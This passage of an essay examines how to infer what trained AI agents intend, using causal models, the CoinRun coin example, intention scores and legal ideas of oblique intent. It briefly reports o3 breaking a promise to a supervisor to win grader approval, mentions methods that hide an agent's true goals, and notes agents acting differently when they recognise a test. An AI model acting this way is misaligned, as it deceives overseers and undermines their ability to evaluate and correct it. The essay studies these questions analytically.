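| Heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

These findings match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers. The thesis acknowledges that a thorough validation would also compare the scores with people's judgements of the same drivers, which nobody has yet done. The middle score fits the driver who ignores pedestrians, since that driver is reckless and the thesis suggests that recklessness and negligence tend to produce middling scores. But a driver who wanted to hit the pedestrian and was bad at it might get the same score.

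This test measures how effectively a policy produces a result, not whether the result is the reason for the policy, so it cannot distinguish an aim from a reliable side effect. If Bob sets a fire to collect insurance, and the fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, which would otherwise have been safe, his quotient for destroying the car is 1, the same as for collecting the insurance.

The coin and the end of the level create the same difficulty, because their best, worst and actual probabilities are identical in training. If the best policy succeeds in 95 per cent of levels, the worst in none and the agent in 90 per cent, the agent's quotient is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for both outcomes. No amount of data from those levels would separate them.

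Moving the coin helps less than one might expect. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained still got the coin in about 59 per cent of their test levels, apparently because it often ran into the coin on its way. If the best possible policy would have got the coin in 95 per cent of those levels and the worst in none, the agent's quotient for the coin is about 0.62. By the collision study's thresholds, that score is inconclusive, even though the agent seems to have placed no value on the coin. To produce a low score, a tester would have to put the coin where an agent running to the right would never touch it by accident.

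### What would have happened without the agent

Compagno and Zennaro infer what an agent intends by building a *structural final model*. One half describes the undisturbed system, the other half describes the same system after the agent has acted, and a rule connects the two. In their heating example, the agent sets the heater according to how warm the room would have been if it had not acted.

In the simulation, the weather and the heater's undisturbed state are independent, and each has two equally likely values. The agent turns the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if not.

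| Weather | Heater, if left alone | Room, if left alone | Heater, as the agent sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | Cold | On |
| Cold | On | Warm | Off |
| Warm | Off | Warm | Off |
| Warm | On | Very warm | Off |

An observer sees only the weather, the final position of the heater and the resulting temperature. Without an agent, the heater would be on half the time in any weather, but with an agent it is on half the time in cold weather and never in warm weather. A statistical test on 10,000 simulated cases easily detected the heater's dependence on the weather. Since nothing in the undisturbed system connects the two, Compagno and Zennaro take the dependence as a sign that somebody has intervened.

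In the second row of the table, the heater would have been on and the room warm, but the agent turns the heater off and leaves the room cold. It does this because its rule can depend only on the temperature it anticipates, so it cannot distinguish a room that the weather keeps warm from one that the heater keeps warm. An agent that really wanted a warm room would need to know why the room was going to be warm.

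Compagno and Zennaro test which effect an agent is aiming for by intervening on the effects one at a time. In their simulation, an agent that gets both pleasure and lung damage from smoking smokes about 60 per cent of the time. Removing the damage does not change this rate, but when they set the pleasure to zero, the agent never smokes. They conclude that its smoking depends on pleasure and not on damage.

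This experiment withholds an outcome instead of guaranteeing it, so it can show which variable an agent responds to without establishing that the agent acts to bring that variable about. Somebody who smokes for pleasure would have no reason to smoke if the same pleasure came anyway. But the simulated agent's rule is to smoke whenever pleasure is above a certain level, so it would smoke every time if high pleasure were guaranteed. It treats pleasure as a cue, like a woman who puts on music whenever she is in a good mood.

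Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure and that it acts before the background conditions in its forecast change. They do not require it to be rational or to choose the best available action. This is an advantage over definitions based on expected utility, because trained systems often meet neither requirement. But their method for discovering intentions requires experiments, since they leave inference from passive observation to future work. Some agents are also undetectable in principle. For example, if a man lowers his arm at exactly the speed an anaesthetised arm would fall, the data contain no sign that he acted.

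They also object to models that represent the agent as a set of variables, and they count Ward and colleagues' decision and utility nodes as an example. One objection is that such models create loops. If the temperature affects the agent's intention, the intention affects the heater, and the heater affects the temperature, then the temperature is among its own causes. This objection seems mistaken for causal influence diagrams, in which all the arrows run forwards from the decision to its results and on to the utility. The agent's choice of policy reflects its interest in those results, so the diagram needs no arrow from them back to the decision.

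Their other objection is more persuasive. Once a model includes the agent, it no longer separates how the system behaves on its own from how it behaves when someone intervenes. A diagram of CoinRun with a decision node already assumes there is an agent, so it can't be used to find out whether there is one.

Their own approach still would not show whether the coin agent was trying to get the coin or reach the end of the level in training. If nobody presses any buttons, the character stays at the start of every level, and neither outcome occurs. Because this baseline is the same for both outcomes, a rule that responds to one fits the data exactly as well as a rule that responds to the other.

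### Incentives and obstacles

Two experiments from 2026 used recent language models, which are closer to the kind of system people now worry about. Neither experiment guaranteed an outcome, though each could be adapted to do so.

Højmark and colleagues gave o3 new beliefs about its grader, which changed what it had to do to earn approval. A test that guaranteed approval would have to convince o3 that the grader gives full marks whatever o3 does. If o3 then stopped breaking its promise to the supervisor, that would be good evidence that it had broken the promise to get approval. If it kept breaking the promise, it might want to finish the task for its own sake, or it might just be in the habit of finishing tasks.

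Gervais and Nay sabotaged an AI agent's attempts to build a server with a login system. This made the outcome harder to reach, which is close to the opposite of guaranteeing it. The agent's persistence is good evidence that it was pursuing a goal, since a mere habit would probably have failed at the first missing program. It is weaker evidence of which goal, because the agent would look for a way around a missing program whether it wanted to build a working server, win the user's approval or obey its instructions.

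A tester could provide the corresponding guarantee by starting some trials with a working server already in place. An agent that wanted the server to work should check it and then stop. If it deleted the server and built another, it would seem to want something else, such as to have carried out the instruction to build one. This test may not distinguish all three candidates, however. An agent that stopped might have wanted the server for its own sake, or only because the user wanted it. A tester could separate these by having the user say that he no longer needs a server.

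### Changing the outcome without changing the goal

Another advantage of putting a finished server where the agent will find it with its own tools is that the agent's instructions can stay the same. A language model gets both information about the world and instructions from its prompt, so any added sentence, including an announcement that the server works, may change its goal. One sentence may well have done this in the translation case. Extra training is even riskier because it alters the network that the researchers want to test.

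The test works only if the agent believes that the server it finds is real. If it suspects the server is a fake, it may build another even though its only aim is to have a working server. A tester could check the agent's belief by asking it to predict whether a user could log in, or by offering it a choice that makes sense only if the server works.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that researchers have developed reinforcement learning methods that hide an agent's true goals, which could mislead anyone who tries to infer those goals from its behaviour. If such an agent changes its policy, the change might show only that it has worked out what the tester is looking for.

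Ward and colleagues say that inferring intentions from behaviour requires the observer and the agent to share a causal model of the environment. The thesis gives an example of what goes wrong without one. A self-driving car has a faulty sign reader that mistakes 30 for 80, so it accelerates to 80 in every 30 km/h zone. Its quotient for speeding in those zones is high, so the method finds evidence that the car intends to speed there, although it is only trying to drive at the limit.

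The thesis defends this result by arguing that, for other road users, the faulty car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That may be enough to decide whether to take the car off the road. But the equivalence lasts only as long as the fault does. If an engineer repairs the sign reader, the faulty car will slow down to 30, while a car that intended to speed in those zones would now read the sign correctly and still drive at 80. The repair changes what the car believes but not its goal, so it reveals an intention that no record of the car's past speeds could have shown.

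## How the choice of variables, alternatives and side effects changes the answer

Two people can agree about everything a system would do and still disagree about what it intended, because they describe the case with different variables or compare the system's choice with different alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and call intention "very much model dependent". A variant of the trolley problem shows how far intention depends on the choice of model rather than on a fact about the agent.

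### Hitting a man and killing him

In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back and rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people. A man is on the side track, and the trolley will stop if it hits him. Hank knows this and throws the switch. Suppose the five lives are worth 5 to him, the man's death −1, and the effort of throwing the switch −0.1. Throwing the switch is then worth 3.9, and leaving it alone 0.

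Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the case in two ways. One model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops, and the hit causes both the death and the stop. The other has no variable for the hit, and the death itself stops the trolley. The table shows what leaving the switch alone would be worth to Hank in each model.

| What we hold fixed, as if Hank had thrown the switch | Separate variables for hit and death | One variable, the death |
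|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | 4 | – |
| The man dies | −1 | 4 |
| The trolley stops | 5 | 5 |

Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for hitting and killing, but he intends to kill him if one variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if Hank cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

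Even with separate variables, Hank could still be guilty of murder, because hitting somebody with a trolley is grievous bodily harm and, under the prosecutors' guidance mentioned earlier, an intent to cause that is enough. The choice of model would matter more if the man survived and prosecutors charged Hank with attempted murder, which requires an intent to kill.

It is also doubtful that the two models disagree about any fact. Hank would still throw the switch if the man were going to survive the impact, but not if the trolley were going to hit the man anyway. We can express both facts with separate variables for being hit and being killed. With a single variable, "death" covers both, so we can't ask about them separately. That leaves out something true about Hank if he can tell the two apart, but it may leave out nothing if he can't.

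### A student who wants good grades and a job

Adding a variable can also restore an intention that a simpler model leaves out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who can study for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, but it gets her good grades, which add 10, and the grades get her a job, which adds another 10. The net utility of studying is therefore 19.

If the job were certain anyway, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study for the grades. If the grades were certain, the job would follow from them, and not studying would be worth 20. So the grades are a minimal set on their own, and no minimal set includes the job. The definition therefore wrongly implies that she intends to get good grades but not to get a job.

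The remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and to move the 10 points from the grades to that variable. Guaranteeing only the accomplishment, or only the job, makes not studying worth 10. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 20, so the two together form a minimal set and she intends both. She still intends the grades, as the means to both.

The simpler model fails because she wants the grades both for themselves and as a means to getting the job. In that model, she intends to get the job only if she values the grades at no more than 1, the utility she loses by studying. This is very odd, because caring more about her grades shouldn't stop her from intending to get a job. Ward and colleagues' Definition 6 gives the same result, since the example has only one setting.

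The problem could easily arise with trained systems. Suppose engineers give a coding agent 10 points when its program passes the tests and 10 more when a customer accepts it, and customers accept every program that passes. If the agent's utility is that reward minus 1 for writing the program, the agent does not intend the customer to accept the program. An engineer who got this result should check whether the diagram is at fault before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

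### When the coin and the end are one variable

In CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so a modeller might reasonably use a single variable for whether the agent finishes the level. The designers wanted the agent to finish, and the agent steered towards finishing, so in this model they intend the same thing. The model cannot represent the possibility that the designers wanted the coin while the agent was heading for the far right. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares choosing variables to choosing a language for the discussion, because nobody can create new events during the discussion.

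The single variable for finishing stops working when somebody moves the coin. Suppose the agent runs to the far right without touching the coin. If we count this as finishing, finishing no longer brings the reward. If we don't, running to the far right no longer leads to finishing. Either way, one of the model's equations is false, so we have to split the variable.

This is a good reason to prefer the model with two variables, and it does not depend on taste. But it became available only after the coin had moved. Before that, an engineer would have had to imagine a level where the coin was not at the end, which is more or less what the designers in this example failed to do.

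### Whose variables?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's advice about Hank suggests that we should use the distinctions the agent can draw, because what an agent intends depends on how it sees its situation. To find these distinctions in a trained network, we would have to examine its internals, as researchers did when they found circuits that tracked a goal in a maze-solving network, but we may find none. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* concedes that talk of belief may be a stretch for an agent with no model of its world, since the agent does not know whether its action could bring about a result.

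Relying only on the system's own distinctions would also make some failures hard to describe. If the CoinRun network does not represent the coin, a model built only from what the network represents has no variable for the coin, and we cannot use it to state that the agent ran past the coin. It could also make legal intent easier to avoid. Ashton thinks an algorithm could conceivably avoid directly intending a crime by misjudging how likely its actions are to cause the result, and a system with no variable for a harm would avoid intending it even more simply.

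The designers' variables suit the question of whether the designers got what they wanted. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent at the level of the design, so an outcome is intentional if the designers chose the algorithm's architecture to cause it. By this standard, getting the coin in CoinRun was intentional, if we count the reward as part of the design. This fairly describes what the designers were doing, but it leaves out reaching the far right of the level, which nobody designed the agent to do for its own sake.

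Courts need variables that match the offences, such as death and serious injury. In two cases that Ashton discusses, the courts applied the law's categories to the facts as the defendant believed them. In one, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however he might have described it. In the other, a man brought cannabis into the country believing it was currency, and wrongly thought that importing currency was a crime. He was not guilty of attempting to import a prohibited substance, because importing currency, which is what he believed he was doing, was legal.

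To compare a trained system's intentions with its designers', we need to include every distinction that matters to either of them. In CoinRun that means both the coin and the far right of the level, even if the agent ignores the coin and the designers never considered the far right. Leaving either out would decide the result of the comparison in advance. An analysis of liability also needs to include the harms the law recognises. Adding variables may produce more debatable intentions, as it did for the student, but it lets us ask what each party would do if one outcome could occur without the other.

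### Compared with what?

The reference set, which contains the alternatives to the agent's actual choice, also affects the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain why with the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who can fund either a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run, so the first is worth 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0. He chooses the first.

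| What we hold fixed, as if Daniel had funded his chosen programme | Value of the other programme | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing support for schools is enough to make Daniel switch to the other programme, so he intends to support only schools. If it contains only doing nothing, we must guarantee support for both schools and clinics before he loses his reason to act, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the second answer as right and the first as a problem.

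These may be better understood as answers to different questions. Daniel gave money because he wanted to support schools and clinics, and he preferred this programme to the other because it supported more schools. Both statements can be true in the example.

In another of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and working subtracts 1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the other would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7.

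If the alternative is not working, guaranteeing him the money makes not working worth 5, and guaranteeing his girlfriend's admiration makes it worth 3. He would stay at home only if both were guaranteed, which makes not working worth 8, so he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, guaranteeing her admiration raises that job's value from 6 to 9. In that case he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money in either job.

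Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, any rescue counts as −1, and saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes, which counts as −10.5. He saves George because that has a total value of 9, while saving Tom and Jim has a total value of 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George but doesn't intend to keep his shoes clean. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends both, because he would
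 have saved Tom and Jim, for a total value of 19, if his shoes were going to stay clean anyway.

The designers' intention can also depend on the alternative we choose. If we compare releasing a system with not releasing it, they may intend only that it collect the coin. If we compare releasing it now with releasing it after a month of safety tests, they may intend to save the cost of the tests. We would miss this second intention if we included only the first alternative.

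### Alternatives for a policy that never chose

A trained policy's alternatives are much less clear than Daniel's. Ward and colleagues define the reference set as policies "which the agent could have followed instead", but a finished network contains only one policy. We also can't compare what the network does with what it normally does, because the two are the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if an agent takes the default action, that action cannot also be the only alternative.

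Suppose the CoinRun agent assigns a value of 10 to reaching the far right, −1 to running and −0.5 to jumping. An enemy is in the way, and hitting it ends the episode. The agent runs and jumps over the enemy, for a total value of 8.5.

If the alternative is standing still, the agent intends to reach the far right, because a guarantee of getting there would make standing still worth 10. It does not intend to avoid the enemy, since it would avoid the enemy by standing still too. If the alternative is running without jumping, a guarantee that the enemy won't stop it makes that policy worth 9, so the agent intends to avoid the enemy as well as to reach the far right. We can therefore be more confident that the agent intends to reach the far right than that it intends to avoid the enemy, because reaching the far right comes out as intended with either alternative.

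Training may give us a principled way to choose the alternatives. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* describes how, when an agent finds that one action is more likely than another to bring about a rewarded result, training makes the first action more probable and the second less. If the agent often ran into enemies before it learned to jump, then training discouraged running without jumping, so that seems a better alternative to use than a policy nobody ever tried.

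However, the training algorithm, not the finished agent, compared the two actions, and it used the designers' reward. The agent's own utility may be different. We can learn from the training history which alternatives were real possibilities, but not what the agent would have gained from them.

### Side effects that somebody foresaw

So far, a side effect has counted as unintended however certain the agent was that it would happen. Criminal lawyers often cannot accept this. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance in *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015). Under the law of England and Wales, a jury may find that he intended the deaths on board if it is sure that death or serious harm was a virtual certainty and that he realised this.

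Suppose, though, that the bomb is unreliable and probably won't go off. The deaths are then far from certain, but it would be strange if a bad bomb improved his legal position. A Home Office draft bill deals with this by considering what he knows would happen if he succeeded in his purpose. Ashton includes both ideas in his formal definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these holds:

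- (a) P(side effect, given the action) > C
- (b) P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

C is a threshold between 0 and 1 that represents virtual certainty, and the probabilities are the agent's own.

In Ashton's example, the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. On the numbers used earlier, an explosion is worth 80 to the owner, so planting the bomb is worth 1.2, slightly more than the 1 he gets from going shopping. The overall probability that the passengers die is 0.015, far below any sensible threshold for clause (a). But he collects the insurance only if the plane explodes and the passengers die, so the probability in clause (b) is 1 and he obliquely intends their deaths. The result would be the same if undercover police had sold him a fake bomb, as long as he believed it might explode.

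Clause (a) is too broad because it does not require the action to cause the side effect. If the model had a variable for whether the sun rises the next day, the owner would obliquely intend the sunrise. Ashton's informal version does require causation, and the formal version needs to as well.

Whether an outcome counts as a side effect can also depend on how the model divides outcomes into variables. Ashton discusses a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. If one variable records whether the child is unhurt, injured or dead, the father acts to affect that variable, so its value cannot be a side effect. If the model has separate variables for survival and broken bones, he intends the child to survive and obliquely intends the broken bones. Most of us would not blame him in either case, but we need more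 than a definition of intention to explain why.

### Designers who foresee harm

The two clauses apply readily to people who deploy a system. The designers in the earlier example expect their system to collect the coin 95 per cent of the time and to collide otherwise, so the probability of a collision is 0.05 overall and 0 given success. They therefore don't obliquely intend the collisions under either clause.

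Now suppose the system wipes another player's saved progress in 99 per cent of the games in which it gets the coin, and never otherwise. The overall probability of this harm is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.98, the harm does not satisfy clause (a) but does satisfy clause (b), so the designers obliquely intend it. Making the system less reliable at getting the coin would not change this, since the harm would still accompany 99 per cent of its successes. With a threshold of 0.995, the designers would not obliquely intend the harm, and Ashton does not specify the threshold.

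Neither clause uses a utility for the side effect, so it doesn't matter whether the designers regret the lost progress or don't care about it, as long as they knew how often it would happen. We also don't need to know what the trained policy is pursuing. Suppose the designers have seen the agent run past a coin, and then release it into levels where running to the far right nearly always breaks something. They obliquely intend the damage, even if nobody can agree whether the agent was trying to reach the far right or just had a habit of running.

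This protection is limited by what the designers believe. If they had never moved the coin and sincerely expected the agent to fetch it, they would not obliquely intend the damage the agent did as it went past the coin. A court would instead have to consider whether they were reckless or negligent.

Repetition raises another difficulty. Ashton notes, in discussing recklessness, that an automated system that repeats a small risk often enough will probably cause at least one bad outcome. With a 5 per cent chance of collision in each game, the probability of at least one collision in 100 games is over 99 per cent. If we treat the whole release as the action and "at least one collision" as the side effect, the designers obliquely intend that side effect after all. This seems too strict, since few people would say that a car maker intends the fatal accidents that are bound to happen in some of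 its cars. It is more sensible to apply the clauses to each game and leave the accumulated risk to the law on recklessness and negligence.

### Is the choice of model arbitrary?

The objection that we can get whatever intention we like by choosing suitable variables, alternatives or units of time would also apply to causation. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes a serious road accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub where he got drunk, and a psychologist his recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable and suits a different choice of variables, but we don't normally infer that nothing caused the crash.

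Causal judgements also rely on something like a reference set. If a man leaves work at his usual time and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving earlier would also have got him home on time. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by appealing to what is normal, and acknowledge that "normal" can refer to statistics, convention or moral obligation.

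Blame also depends on the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a drunk driver who thought he was unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had rather than the ones he did have, and they wouldn't judge the driver by his own probabilities either. Someone has to decide what probabilities the doctor should have had, and how much the burden of acting differently should count as an excuse.

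Causation and blame also depend on the choice of model, but that doesn't make them arbitrary, because people can use evidence to argue for or against a model. Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the variables are chosen, how the world works determines the correct equations. A lawyer who claims that faulty brakes caused an accident has to justify her model, and her opponent can attack it. Similarly, moving the coin refutes a model that treats the coin and the end of the level as one thing.

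Some modelling choices will remain. *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out the theory of causation behind these models, accepts that the choice of variables depends partly on what the model is for. The definition of intention also requires a utility function, and a trained system's utility function is harder to check than an equation.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) also raises the question of who is allowed to create the models and whether they are biased. A firm that diagrams its own product has a reason to leave out the variable for other players' saved progress. An opponent could add the variable and use the system's records to show how often a coin for one player meant a loss for another.
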